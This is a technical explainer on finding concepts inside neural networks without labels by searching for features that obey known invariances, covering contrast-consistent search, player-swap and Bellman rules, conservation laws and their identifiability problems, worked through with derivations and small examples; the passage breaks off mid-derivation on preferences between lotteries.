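# Using Known Invariances of an Environment to Find Concepts Inside Neural Networks Without Labels

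## Finding a concept by the properties it is known to have

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image, a sentence or a position in a board game, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers from the previous layer and applies a simple nonlinear function to the results. A training procedure gradually adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are good. The numbers a layer computes for an input are the layer's activations. A layer with 512 units turns every input into a list of 512 numbers, which one can picture as a point in 512-dimensional space.

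Suppose a researcher wants to know whether that list contains some quantity, say how many more pieces White has than Black. The usual tool is a probe, a small function that reads a quantity off the activations. A linear probe has the form

f(x) = w · a(x) + b

where a(x) is the list of activations for input x, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The dot stands for multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up. The weights w define a direction in activation space, and projecting the activations onto that direction gives a feature, a single number for every input. In supervised probing, the researcher collects some thousands of inputs, labels each with the correct value, and picks the w and b that make the squared differences between f(x) and the labels as small as possible. If the probe then predicts the labels of fresh inputs, the layer carries the quantity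 in a form that a weighted sum can read.

### Why the labels may be missing

People can know the true state of the world without knowing how the network evaluates it. Once a game is over, anyone can label every position in it with the final result. A probe trained on those labels would learn to predict the winner from the activations, but the network's own estimate may be a different and less accurate quantity. In *Finding the estimate of the value of a state in RL agents*, Dumas, Laurito and colleagues trained programs on the video game Pong. The programs' estimates stayed close to even until the ball had passed the paddle, so final scores would have been the wrong labels for those estimates.

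Human labels are also inadequate when the player is superhuman. Chess programs such as Stockfish and AlphaZero surpassed human players long ago, and *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) notes that much about them is still not understood. When such a program prefers a quiet position that grandmasters consider equal, a probe trained on the grandmasters' judgement would at best reproduce that judgement. A second program could supply labels, but they would be that program's own evaluations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that an AI system that outperforms every human-designed tool in a scientific field probably represents something about the world that people do not yet know.

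In both situations, people often know how the concept's values must relate to one another. For example, they know that a position is exactly as bad for Black as it is good for White, even if they don't know how good it is. Such rules are invariances in a broad sense, meaning that the concept must obey them when the state changes in a specified way. An invariance becomes a constraint when it is written as an equation that a probe's outputs should satisfy, and a computer can search for a probe that satisfies it without using any labels.

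### A law of physics in place of labels

In an early demonstration from computer vision, Stewart and Ermon (2016), in *Label-Free Supervision of Neural Networks with Physics and Domain Knowledge*, filmed 65 throws of a pillow, 602 webcam images in all, and trained a network to output the pillow's height in each image without height labels. A falling object's height traces a parabola over time, and gravity fixes its curvature. They therefore fitted the closest parabola with that curvature to the network's outputs for five consecutive frames, then adjusted the network to reduce the gaps between its outputs and the curve. On new images, the outputs had a correlation of 90.1% with heights the researchers had marked by hand. The same kind of network trained on labels reached 94.5%, and random outputs would have scored about 12%.

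The free-fall law does not determine which height counts as zero, so Stewart and Ermon recovered height only up to an added constant. The law also allows mixtures of height and horizontal position. A thrown pillow travels sideways at a nearly steady speed, so its height plus any multiple of its horizontal position traces a parabola of the same curvature. The high correlation suggests that training mixed in little horizontal position, but that was due to the network's design and the training procedure. Stewart and Ermon acknowledged that they relied on this, hoping that wrong solutions would be absent or "too strange to converge to in practice".

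In their second experiment, Stewart and Ermon trained a network to output the horizontal position of a walking man, using the rule that he moves at constant velocity over short stretches. The rule was not enough by itself. If a sequence of positions y satisfies it, so does λy + C for any numbers λ and C. When λ = 0, the output is the same for every image, and without a safeguard the network converged to this degenerate solution every time. They therefore added a bonus for outputs that vary within a clip and a penalty for outputs outside the range 0 to 10. The correlation with the man's true position then reached 95.4%, although this figure is inflated because they fitted a separate scale and offset to each clip before measuring it.

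The third experiment produced a subtler failure. In its images, the cartoon character Peach never appears without Mario, and the only logical rule was that the output for Peach implies the output for Mario. A detector that fires when both characters are present or both are absent would satisfy this rule as well as a true Mario detector. A bonus for variation does not rule it out, because its output also varies from image to image. Such a detector is an impostor, a feature that meets the same constraints as the target concept but is a different quantity. Stewart and Ermon ruled it out by restricting each detector to one small region of the image.

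### Contrast-consistent search

Stewart and Ermon used rules to teach a network something new. The same rules can also help find something that a trained network already contains, by training only a probe and keeping the network's weights fixed. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) introduced the prototype of this approach, contrast-consistent search (CCS), which was designed to find out whether a language model represents a statement as true. Part of the motivation was that people who rate a model's answers cannot correct errors they don't notice.

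The method starts from yes-no questions. For each question the researchers build a contrast pair, two texts on which the concept must take opposite values: "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". They run both through the model, record the activations, and pass these through a linear probe and then a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The two results, p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text, should be the probabilities that each text is true. For one pair the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

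L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

and the full loss is the average over all pairs. The first term is the consistency loss. It vanishes when the two probabilities add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation must. By itself it has a degenerate solution, since a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything satisfies it perfectly. The second term, the confidence loss, vanishes only when one of the two probabilities is 0. It too fails alone, because outputting 0 for everything would satisfy it.

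If a probe outputs p⁺ = 0.8 and p⁻ = 0.3, the consistency loss is (0.8 − 0.7)² = 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.3² = 0.09, for a total of 0.10. The undecided outputs 0.5 and 0.5 would give a total loss of 0.25, all of it from the confidence term. CCS answers the question by averaging p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. Here the average of 0.8 and 0.7 is 0.75, which CCS interprets as "Yes". The loss is zero for outputs of 1 and 0, but also for outputs of 0 and 1. A probe for falsehood can therefore achieve the same loss as a probe for truth, and telling which one the search has found requires information beyond the loss. Burns and colleagues calculated their accuracy figures using whichever interpretation scored better.

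There is also an impostor in plain sight. A feature that is 1 when the text ends in "Yes" and 0 when it ends in "No" has zero loss on every pair and carries no information about cats. Burns and colleagues remove it before the search by normalising the activations. They compute the mean activation vector μ⁺ of all the "Yes" texts and subtract it from each of them, and they do the same with μ⁻ for the "No" texts:

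ã(x⁺) = a(x⁺) − μ⁺,  ã(x⁻) = a(x⁻) − μ⁻

The subtraction removes whatever all the "Yes" texts have in common, leaving the variation from one question to the next. The method also rescales the activations, though this proved inessential. Probes trained this way, without labels, answered questions from ten datasets with an average accuracy of 71.2%. However, the subtraction does not remove a feature that can be mistaken for knowledge if that feature also varies between questions. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) warns that the most salient remaining feature, meaning the one that accounts for the most variation in the activations, need not be knowledge.

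### The general recipe

*Searching for a Model's Concepts by Their Shape*, by Kaarel Hänni and five collaborators, treats CCS as one instance of a general procedure. They call the set of relations a concept satisfies its "shape", and the procedure is to search a network for that shape. For a network that chooses moves in a two-player game, the procedure goes as follows.

1. Choose a concept and treat it as a function of the input. Here it is the network's estimate v(s) of who is winning in position s, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.
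2. Write down relations that the concept satisfies. Most of them connect its values on a small group of inputs. If s′ is the position s seen from the opponent's side, then v(s) = −v(s′).
3. Choose the candidate features. Ideally this would be a list of the features that the network really computes with. Nobody has a method that reliably produces such a list, so in practice the candidates are a family that a computer can search smoothly, such as all linear functions of one layer's activations. Hänni calls these "prefeatures", because the family will almost always include functions that are not features of the network at all.
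4. Turn each relation into a loss. Move everything to one side of the equation and square it, which gives (v(s) + v(s′))² for each pair of positions.
5. Add a term against constant solutions. The output 0 for every position satisfies the swap rule, so subtract some multiple of the variance of v across positions. The range from −1 to 1 keeps this term from growing without limit.
6. Minimise the weighted sum of all the terms over the candidates.
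7. Check what came out. Ask whether anything at least as natural as the target could also reach a low loss, and if so, add a relation that the target satisfies and the rival breaks. For the game there is a calibration test too: collect positions where the feature reads between −0.2 and −0.1 and see whether their results average about −0.15.

Because there are no labels to check against, the calibration test measures whether a feature predicts results accurately. A search that found a badly calibrated player's exact estimate would therefore fail the test.

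The third step matters a great deal because a search over linear functions can find only what a linear function can express. The interpretability company Goodfire argues that networks often represent concepts as curved, multidimensional shapes, and that methods that look for straight lines capture these shapes poorly. A richer family of candidate functions would include such shapes, but it would also include more functions that have the known properties without representing the concept.

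Hänni presented all this as an interim report. Apart from results that predated the framework, such as CCS, nobody had run the experiments it suggested, and he acknowledged that it might lead to nothing in practice. The most attractive argument for the framework is that it may need far fewer properties than supervised probing, where a thousand labels amount to a thousand properties that the probe must match. If two or three rules are enough to find a concept, then very little information is needed to pick it out from everything else the network represents, which would be good evidence that the network represents it naturally. This argument holds only if the search does find the concept.

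The rules that researchers have proposed or tried fall into a few families. The last column gives the constant output, if any, that satisfies the rule and makes an extra term necessary.

| Family | Rule | Example of a concept | Constant that also passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | p(statement) = 1 − p(its negation) | Whether a statement is true | ½ |
| Player swap | v(s) = −v(s′), with s′ the same state from the opponent's side | Who is winning a game of Pong | 0 |
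| Bellman consistency | v(s) = r + γ · (expected v of the next state) | The future reward an agent expects | r/(1 − γ), if every step earns the same reward r |
| Conservation | q(state now) = q(state later) | The energy of a simulated pendulum | Any |
| Equivariance | angle(image turned by α) = angle(image) + α | Which way is down in a picture | None |

In the Bellman rule, r is the immediate reward and γ is a discount, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The function v that satisfies the rule is the value function, which gives the expected future reward from each state under a given way of playing. Using the rule requires the rewards, and when a Bellman loss came up in the discussion of the Pong work by Dumas and colleagues, one participant felt that using the true rewards was "cheating". The other rules in the table require only the ability to construct the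 transformed input or observe the later state. Equivariance means that transforming the input transforms the feature in a known, matching way. Besides rotation, Hänni suggests stretching or shearing the image.

### Defining a term by its theory

The method has a precedent in the philosophy of science, which Hänni acknowledges. Scientific theories introduce words such as "electron" that can't be defined in existing vocabulary, and philosophers have long asked how such words get their meaning. In 1929 Frank Ramsey proposed a construction that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theoretical Terms in Science* (2013) describes in two steps: replace every new term in the theory's axioms with a variable, then put "there exist" in front. Hänni borrows a toy theory in which electrons have charge, things with charge tickle you, and electrons cause lightning. Ramsey's construction turns it into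 "there are an X and a Y such that Xs have Y, things with Y tickle you, and Xs cause lightning." To Ramsify a term is to let it mean whatever makes these sentences true. CCS does this with a theory of two sentences about truth, but it minimises a loss instead of satisfying the sentences exactly.

David Lewis (1970), in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, worked out when such a definition succeeds. If exactly one set of things satisfies the theory, the terms name those things. If nothing satisfies it, as with phlogiston, they name nothing, although Lewis let them name things that came close enough to satisfying it. If several sets of things satisfy it, he held that the terms again name nothing, since any choice among the sets would be arbitrary. The same cases arise in a search through activations. The features that satisfy a given set of constraints form its solution set, and the concept is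 identifiable if that set contains only the concept, up to some stated ambiguity such as sign and scale. Lewis also observed that a stronger theory is less likely to have several solutions and more likely to have none. Hänni describes the same trade-off for networks, where too few relations give the search too little information and too many may make it look for something the network does not contain.

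Lewis thought it reasonable to hope that a good theory has only one solution, but an older objection gives grounds for doubt. Bertrand Russell held that we know only the structure of the physical world. As Votsis recounts in *Is Structure Not Enough*, Max Newman replied in 1928 that any collection of objects can be given any structure, provided it has the right number of members, so we learn almost nothing about the world from a purely structural description except how many things it contains.

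The same objection applies to the player swap. If one position in each of 1,000 pairs is assigned an arbitrary number and the other is assigned its negative, the rule holds exactly. Restricting the search to linear probes does not always help, because a probe on a layer with 4,096 units has enough weights to match almost any such assignment. Testing on new pairs would detect a random assignment, but not a quantity other than the intended concept that obeys the rule on every position.

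Hänni restricts the search to features that a trained network learned because they were useful, betting that few of these will fit the relations by accident. Burns and colleagues similarly write that few other features in a language model are likely to share the consistency properties of truth. Both claims are empirical and may hold for some concepts and rules but not others. Hänni himself gives a discouraging example. Requiring a feature to obey the standard axioms of rational choice between lotteries would not be enough to identify a model's preferences, because ranking lotteries by the expected value of any quantity, such as the number of umbrellas sold, also obeys them.

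### What the evidence has to settle

A low loss shows only that some candidate satisfies the constraints. Three further questions determine whether that candidate is the intended concept, and a result can pass on one and fail on another.

Searching for a concept by its invariance can fail if the network's own version of the concept doesn't obey the rule. The true value of a position changes sign when the players swap, but a network's estimate may not, because training may have left it better at playing one side than the other. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish reverse engineering, which takes a network apart and works out what each part does, from concept-based methods, which start from a human concept and look for a part that matches it. Searching by invariance is a concept-based method, and the network may lack the concept or represent a distorted version of it. For example, a small network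 trained on modular addition turned out to use Fourier transforms, which nobody would have thought to look for. The search returns whatever breaks the rule least, so if the network's real estimate breaks it slightly and some other quantity satisfies it exactly, the search returns the other quantity. The direct test is to take a case where the network's estimate is available, for instance because the network outputs it, and measure how far it departs from the rule.

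Whether anything besides the target concept obeys the rule is partly a mathematical question, which can be answered by working out all the rule's solutions. The rest depends on what a particular network represents and how saliently. In Pong, for example, swapping the players flips the sign of the value, but it also flips the sign of the feature that represents which side of the court the ball is on. Dumas and colleagues found that their search often returned that feature.

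The search may find something the network does not use, because activations contain a good deal of information that has no effect on the output. Sharkey and colleagues list it as an open problem that probes detect correlations rather than causal variables. One can test for this by changing the activations along the direction the probe has found and checking whether the network's behaviour changes as it should if that direction represents the concept. Hänni does not insist on this test, and suggests that an accurate reading of a concept may be worth having even if nobody can use it to edit the network. That is reasonable for someone who wants to learn about chess from a chess program, but much less so for someone who wants to know why the program made a particular move. Passing the test also does not show that the search found the intended concept. A network that plays Pong uses the ball's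 position, so changing its representation of that position would affect its play even if the search was meant to find something else.

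## Derivations: what each rule determines and what it leaves open

A function on the states of a game assigns one number to each state, so a search over all functions of N states starts with N free numbers. Each independent equation reduces the number of free values by one, and the functions that satisfy all the equations form the solution set. Any quantity outside this set breaks the rule in every network, but a simple quantity inside it is a possible rival to the intended concept in any network that represents that quantity.

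Most of the rules cannot determine a concept's sign or scale, however many of them are combined. If two functions obey the player-swap rule, so does their sum, and so does either of them multiplied by 5 or by −1. The same is true of the conservation rule. Determining the sign and scale requires a number from outside these rules, such as a reward or a labelled outcome.

### Swapping the players

Let σ(s) stand for the state s seen from the opponent's side, so that swapping twice gives back the original state. The rule is v(σ(s)) = −v(s). Now take any function g of the state and subtract its value on the swapped state:

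v(s) = g(s) − g(σ(s))

If v(s) = g(s) − g(σ(s)), then on the swapped state v(σ(s)) = g(σ(s)) − g(s) = −v(s), so v obeys the rule for any function g. Every v that obeys the rule also has this form, with g = v/2. The solutions are therefore all the differences between the two sides of the game.

If g counts a player's own pawns, v is the lead in pawns, and if g is the time left on the player's clock, v is the lead in time. In Pong, if g is 1 when the ball is on the player's own half of the court and 0 otherwise, v is 1 or −1 depending on which side the ball is on. If g is instead 1 when the ball is moving towards the player, v gives the side the ball is approaching, another feature that Dumas and colleagues found in place of the value.

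Distorted versions of the value also satisfy the rule. The value's cube changes sign under the swap, and so does the value multiplied by any quantity the swap leaves unchanged, such as the number of moves played. Such a feature would identify the winning player correctly in every position but give the wrong size for the advantage.

The rule does exclude a good deal. Any feature f is the sum of two parts:

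f(s) = ½[f(s) − f(σ(s))] + ½[f(s) + f(σ(s))]

Any feature is the sum of a part that the swap leaves unchanged and a part whose sign it reverses. The rule requires the whole feature to change sign, so the unchanged part must be zero everywhere. This excludes features such as the total number of pieces, the move number and the speed of the ball. If the states form P mirror-image pairs, plus F states that are their own mirror images, the rule reduces the number of free values from 2P + F to P. Roughly half the values therefore remain free, whereas labeling every state would fix them all. CCS has the same weakness because it requires p − ½ to change sign between a statement and its negation, and Farquhar and colleagues have proved theorems that show this.

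Restricting the search to linear probes shrinks the set further. A probe w · a(s) + b obeys the rule on a pair when

w · [a(s) + a(σ(s))] + 2b = 0

For this to hold on every pair, w must be perpendicular to every direction in which the summed activations vary from pair to pair. If the sums vary in 400 of a layer's 512 dimensions, a 112-dimensional space of directions still satisfies the rule exactly. A bonus for variation then favours the direction in that space with the largest spread, which is a measure of how salient the direction is, not of whether it is related to winning.

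### Bellman consistency with known rewards

The Bellman rule is much stronger when the researcher knows the rewards. For a fixed policy, meaning a fixed way of choosing actions, it reads

v(s) = r(s) + γ · E[v(s′)]

where s′ is the next state and E stands for the expected value. Suppose two functions u and v both satisfy this at every state. Subtracting one equation from the other cancels the reward:

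u(s) − v(s) = γ · E[u(s′) − v(s′)]

Let D be the largest gap between u and v at any state. An average of gaps cannot exceed the largest gap, so the right-hand side is at most γD in size, and therefore D ≤ γD. Since γ is below 1, D must be 0. So u and v are the same function, and the value function is the only solution.

The same argument gives a way to compute the solution. We start with any guess, put it into the right-hand side, and use the result as the next guess. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) gives both results as the standard justification for using the equation.

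Suppose two states, A and B, alternate forever, with a reward of 1 on leaving A, 0 on leaving B, and a discount of 0.9. Then v(A) = 1 + 0.9 · v(B) and v(B) = 0.9 · v(A). Substituting gives v(A) = 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26 and v(B) ≈ 4.74. Starting from a guess of 0 for both, the successive guesses are (1, 0), (1, 0.9) and (1.81, 0.9). The larger of the two errors falls from 5.26 to 4.74, then 4.26, then 3.84, shrinking by a tenth each time.

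Unlike the swap rule, this rule includes a number from outside, the reward. Doubling both values breaks the equation at A, where the left-hand side would be 10.53 and the right-hand side 9.53. Adding 1 to both values also breaks it, but the two sides then differ by only 0.1.

But this solution depends only on the environment, the rewards and the policy, not on the network. A researcher who knows all three could calculate the value function directly and use it as labels. When the rewards are known, the rule is therefore more useful for testing whether a network represents the correct value than for finding what incorrect value it represents instead.

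### Small errors and missing states

Uniqueness requires the equation to hold exactly and at every state. A real search achieves neither. Fujimoto and colleagues studied what happens then, using two measures. The value error Δ(s) is the difference between a candidate and the true value. The Bellman error ε(s) is the difference between the two sides of the equation, which is what a search can measure. They are related by

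ε(s) = Δ(s) − γ · E[Δ(s′)]

so errors that persist from one state to the next mostly cancel. With γ = 0.99, a candidate that is 1 too high everywhere has a Bellman error of only 0.01. If it is instead 1 too high or 1 too low at random, the average size of its Bellman error is about 1. To reach a Bellman error of 1 with a constant offset, the candidate would have to be 100 too high. In general, an average Bellman error of 1 at this discount is compatible with an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

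This suggests that a search through activations will return slowly changing features as false positives, because any such feature nearly satisfies the rule when rewards are rare and the discount is close to 1. The material balance in chess, for example, stays the same for many moves in a row, so its Bellman error is small on most of them, whether or not it predicts the winner well.

Missing states cause a worse problem, because a wrong value function can then have a Bellman error of exactly zero on the data. Fujimoto and colleagues give an example with two states in which every reward is 0, so the true value is 0 everywhere. The data contain one transition, from s₀ to s₁, and nothing about what follows s₁. With a discount of 0.9, the values v(s₀) = 90 and v(s₁) = 100 satisfy the Bellman equation on all the data, since 90 = 0 + 0.9 · 100. Any other value of v(s₀) would also work, with v(s₁)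 = v(s₀) / 0.9. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that whenever the data omit a situation that the policy can reach from the recorded ones, infinitely many wrong functions have no Bellman error on the data.

Their experiments show that this happens in practice. They trained value functions for five simulated robots using two methods. One directly minimised the squared gap between the two sides of the equation. The other, fitted Q-evaluation, fitted the left-hand side to a right-hand side that was held fixed and updated periodically. On data from a very noisy version of the humanoid robot's policy, direct minimisation reached a mean squared Bellman error of 0.07, but its values were off by 63% of the average true value. Fitted Q-evaluation had a mean squared Bellman error of 484, but its values were off by only 10%.

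A probe trained to minimise the equation's squared error uses the method that did worse, but there are two reasons to expect better from it than the humanoid result suggests. First, the researcher can record complete games played by the network itself, which leaves no gaps in the trajectories. On data gathered with the policy being evaluated, Fujimoto and colleagues found that Bellman error and value error correlated strongly among functions trained by the same method. Second, a linear probe on 512 units has only 513 adjustable numbers, far fewer than the equations that thousands of transitions supply, so it is much less able than a deep network to fit them with a wrong function. However, the layer may not represent the true value linearly, in which case the best-fitting probe may be something else.

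### Bellman consistency with unknown rewards

If the researcher does not know the rewards, the rule determines nothing. Take any function v and define the reward as

r(s) = v(s) − γ · E[v(s′)]

Moving the last term to the other side gives the Bellman equation, so v is the value function for this reward. Any feature that a search returns is therefore the value function for some reward. In the example with alternating states, values of 3 for A and 7 for B are correct if the reward is −3.3 on leaving A and 4.3 on leaving B.

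It might seem that watching what the agent does would narrow this down. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, showed that for one common model of an agent it does not. Their agent earns a small bonus for unpredictability, so it chooses better actions more often without choosing them every time. For any policy of this kind and any function v, they construct exactly one reward under which the policy is optimal and v is its value function:

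r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ · E[v(s′)]

Here π(a|s) is the probability of choosing action a in state s, λ is the weight of the bonus, and the expectation is over the states that a can lead to. With 10 states and 4 actions, the reward consists of 40 numbers. The policy provides 30 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each state must add up to 1. The remaining 10 are the values of the states, which can be chosen freely. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) builds on the same count of one free number per state.

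An older result on reward shaping explains why behaviour reveals so little about value. Reward shaping means adding extra rewards to help an agent learn faster, and careless versions go wrong. In lecture slides on the subject, Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a simulated cyclist that earned a bonus for riding towards its goal but paid no penalty for riding away. It learned to ride in circles. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that one kind of bonus is always safe. Choose any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and add

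γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along a path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

because every term except −Φ(s₀) cancels with a term in the next bracket. The total depends only on where the path starts, so the bonus cannot make one course of action look better than another. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other addition to the reward can lead to worse policies unless one knows more about the environment.

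The bonus leaves the best behaviour unchanged but subtracts Φ(s) from the value of every state. Since Φ can be any function, the new values can be anything. If Φ equals the original value function, the new value is 0 everywhere.

Even the whole course of training may not distinguish the alternatives. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares a learner that receives the shaping bonus with one that does not, but whose initial estimates are higher by Φ. The two make the same updates throughout, and for a broad class of policies their behaviour is indistinguishable, although their estimates always differ by Φ. A network that only chooses moves needs to compare the moves available in one state, and that comparison does not depend on Φ, so the network may have no particular value function for a search to find.

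*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly how much such data leave open. If an agent chooses better actions with higher probability, its policy determines the reward up to shaping and changes that leave every action's expected reward the same. If the agent always chooses a best action, its policy determines even less. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends results of this kind beyond finite lists of states and actions.

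Cao and colleagues found that the policies of two agents with the same reward usually determine that reward, up to an added constant, if the agents have different discounts or act in environments that respond differently to their actions. For a trained network, this would require a second network trained on the same reward with a different discount. A more practical option is to assume something about the reward.

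### A random walk from 0 to 4

Many games give no reward until they end, so the researcher knows that nearly all the rewards are zero. Without discounting, the Bellman rule then becomes an averaging rule, under which the value of a state equals the expected value of the next state. This rule has more than one solution, and the contraction argument does not apply because it requires a discount factor below 1.

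In a small example, players A and B have four tokens between them. Each round, they toss a fair coin and the loser gives the winner a token, until one of them has none left. Let x be the number of tokens A holds. From 1, 2 or 3, x goes up or down by one with equal probability, and the game ends at 0 or 4. Doyle and Snell's *Random walks and electric networks* (2000) describes the same process as a man wandering along Madison Avenue between a bar and his home.

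A function on this game consists of five numbers, v(0) to v(4). Swapping the players turns x into 4 − x, so the swap rule requires

v(0) = −v(4),  v(1) = −v(3),  v(2) = 0

This leaves two free numbers, v(3) and v(4). The averaging rule by itself requires

v(1) = ½[v(0) + v(2)],  v(2) = ½[v(1) + v(3)],  v(3) = ½[v(2) + v(4)]

Each equation makes the steps on either side of a position equal, so all four steps are equal and the solutions are the straight lines a + bx. This also leaves two free numbers, a and b. Imposing both rules means choosing the lines that pass through 0 at x = 2, which are

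v(x) = b(x − 2)

Only one free number remains. There were six equations for five unknowns, but they overlap, and only four are independent.

One labelled outcome fixes the sign and scale. If a win for A is worth 1, then v(4) = 1 and b = ½, which gives the values −1, −½, 0, ½ and 1. These are correct, since A wins from x with probability x/4. The label has to rule out some of the remaining candidates, though. Learning that v(2) = 0 would not have helped, because v(2) = 0 for all of them.

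The two rules exclude different impostors.

| Candidate | Values at x = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | Changes sign under the swap? | Equals its expected next value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is ahead | −1, −1, 0, 1, 1 | Yes | No |
| Number of tokens A holds | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | No | Yes |
| Expected number of rounds left | 0, 3, 4, 3, 0 | No | No |
| Expected result for A | −1, −½, 0, ½, 1 | Yes | Yes |

"Who is ahead" corresponds to the ball's side in Pong. It violates the averaging rule at x = 3, where its value is 1 but the average of its neighbours is ½. The expected number of rounds left fails both tests, but it satisfies a Bellman equation with a reward of 1 per round, so a researcher who did not specify the reward would have to accept it.

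A's lead in tokens, 2(x − 2), is missing from the table because it is proportional to the expected result, so no rule about outputs can distinguish the two in this game. The two differ if the player who is ahead wins each toss with probability ⅔. The expected result at x = 3 is then ⅔, while the lead, scaled to be 1 at x = 4, is still ½, which breaks the averaging rule. How well a rule identifies a concept can therefore depend on the game.

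The walk is also an unusually easy case because it can end in only two ways. *The Cover Time of Random Walks on Graphs* (2012) proves that, in a finite network of states, the averaging rule has exactly one solution for any numbers assigned to the final states, which is the expected number on reaching a final state. Chess has very many final positions, and each assignment of numbers to them gives another solution, including the probability of a draw and the expected difference in pawns when the game ends. The swap rule excludes the probability of a draw, which is the same for both players, but not the expected difference in pawns. To exclude that, the researcher has to require that every checkmate by the same side counts equally, however many pawns are left. The rules of chess supply these labels for the final positions, so nobody has to evaluate a position that is still in play.

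Chance also makes it harder to search using recorded games, because a recording shows only one of the possible next states. In the random walk, the correct value function goes up or down by ½ in every round, so its squared gap on each recorded step is ¼ even though its Bellman error is zero. A constant has a squared gap of 0, so minimising the squared gap over recorded steps favours the constant over the correct value function. Fujimoto and colleagues avoided this well-known problem, called double sampling, by using environments without chance. In environments with chance, the researcher needs to average the gap over several possible next states before squaring it, or add a term that rewards variation.

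### Quantities that stay constant

A conserved quantity stays constant along each trajectory, the path a system's state follows over time. *From Data to Laws* (2026) expresses this as a loss, which is the variance of the candidate quantity along each trajectory, averaged over trajectories. Mebratie, Nather and colleagues point out in *Machine Learning Conservation Laws of Dynamical systems* (2024) that a system with one conserved quantity has infinitely many, because any function of conserved quantities also stays constant.

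A weight on a spring has position x and momentum p, in units that make its energy E = ½(x² + p²). As the weight oscillates, the point (x, p) moves around a circle of radius √(2E). A function that stays constant along every such circle can depend only on the radius, so the solution set consists of all functions of E. These include the energy itself, its square, the amplitude √(2E), and whether E is greater than 3.

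How much this ambiguity matters depends on the purpose. The amplitude is good enough for ranking runs by energy, but not for adding their energies, because doubling the amplitude quadruples the energy. Skalse and colleagues make the same point about rewards, where an ambiguity is harmless if every remaining candidate leads to the same result in the intended use.

The ambiguity is more serious with two springs that do not affect each other. Their energies, E₁ and E₂, both stay constant, so every function of the two does too, including E₁ + E₂, E₁ − E₂ and E₁ · E₂. The conservation rule gives no reason to choose the total energy over E₁ alone. If the springs have the same frequency, the lag between their cycles also stays constant.

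According to Mebratie and colleagues, a system whose state consists of D numbers has at most D − 1 conserved quantities that are not functions of one another, and when it has that many, their values identify the trajectory. The state of two springs consists of four numbers, two positions and two momenta, so E₁, E₂ and the lag are the maximum of three. *From Flow-Box Invariants to Global Conservation Laws* (2026) distinguishes conservation laws that hold in a small region from those that hold everywhere. If the ratio of the springs' frequencies is irrational, their motion eventually comes arbitrarily close to every combination of phases, so a continuous function that stays constant for all time can depend only on E₁ and E₂. Over a short stretch of time, a third quantity still looks conserved.

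Any feature that identifies the trajectory also satisfies the rule. If a researcher films each run against a wall of a different colour, the wall's colour stays constant within a run and varies between runs, just as the energy does. A network that reads a whole sequence might store the first frame, which is equally constant. Testing on new trajectories would not distinguish the wall's colour from the energy, but filming every run against the same wall would, because the rule rewards variation between runs and the colour would no longer vary.

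Hänni proposed searching a network that predicts physical systems for several uncorrelated features that stay constant over time, and asked whether the search would return the familiar quantities or only linear combinations of them. For linear probes, the answer follows from what the layer contains. Suppose a layer represents x₁², p₁², x₂² and p₂² for two springs with the same mass and stiffness. A linear probe has four weights and a constant. Its output stays constant on every trajectory only if x₁² and p₁² have equal weights and x₂² and p₂² have equal weights, so the solutions are

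αE₁ + βE₂ + c

Restricting the search to linear probes rules out the squares, products and logarithms of the energies, and also the lag. The search can then recover the space that E₁ and E₂ span, but not which linear combinations in that space are E₁ and E₂. Requiring the features to be uncorrelated does not help much, because if E₁ and E₂ are uncorrelated and have equal variance, their sum and difference are also uncorrelated. Three runs with known and suitably different energies would determine α, β and c.

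How well the restriction works depends on what the layer represents. If the layer represents the logarithm of E₁ along some direction as well as E₁ itself, a linear probe can return either. If the layer represents only the raw positions and momenta, a linear probe finds no conserved quantity, because no weighted sum of them stays constant.

Other methods stop a search from returning the same information twice. *Machine Learning of Nonlinear Waves* (2025) reviews two. One penalises candidates whose gradients, the directions in which they increase fastest, are not perpendicular. The other, neural deflation, finds the quantities one at a time and changes the loss so that functions of those already found no longer pass. These methods can show how many independent quantities there are, but not which ones a physicist would name. For example, the gradients of E₁ and E₂ are perpendicular, but so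 are those of the total energy and the ratio E₁/E₂.

### Preferences between lotteries

The axioms of rational choice look more demanding, because there are several of them and they concern preference specifically. They apply to lotteries, which yield outcomes with given probabilities. Any two lotteries must be comparable, and preferences must be transitive. If someone prefers L to M and M to N, some mixture of L and N must be better than M and another must be worse. Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, must not change which of the two is preferable. Hänni suggests turning each axiom into a loss and searching a model for a feature that satisfies them all.

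Ranking lotteries by the expected value of any quantity X, such as the number of umbrellas sold, passes each of these tests. Numbers are always comparable and their order is transitive. The expected value of a mixture is

E[X in the mixture] = q · E[X in L] + (1 − q) · E[X in N]

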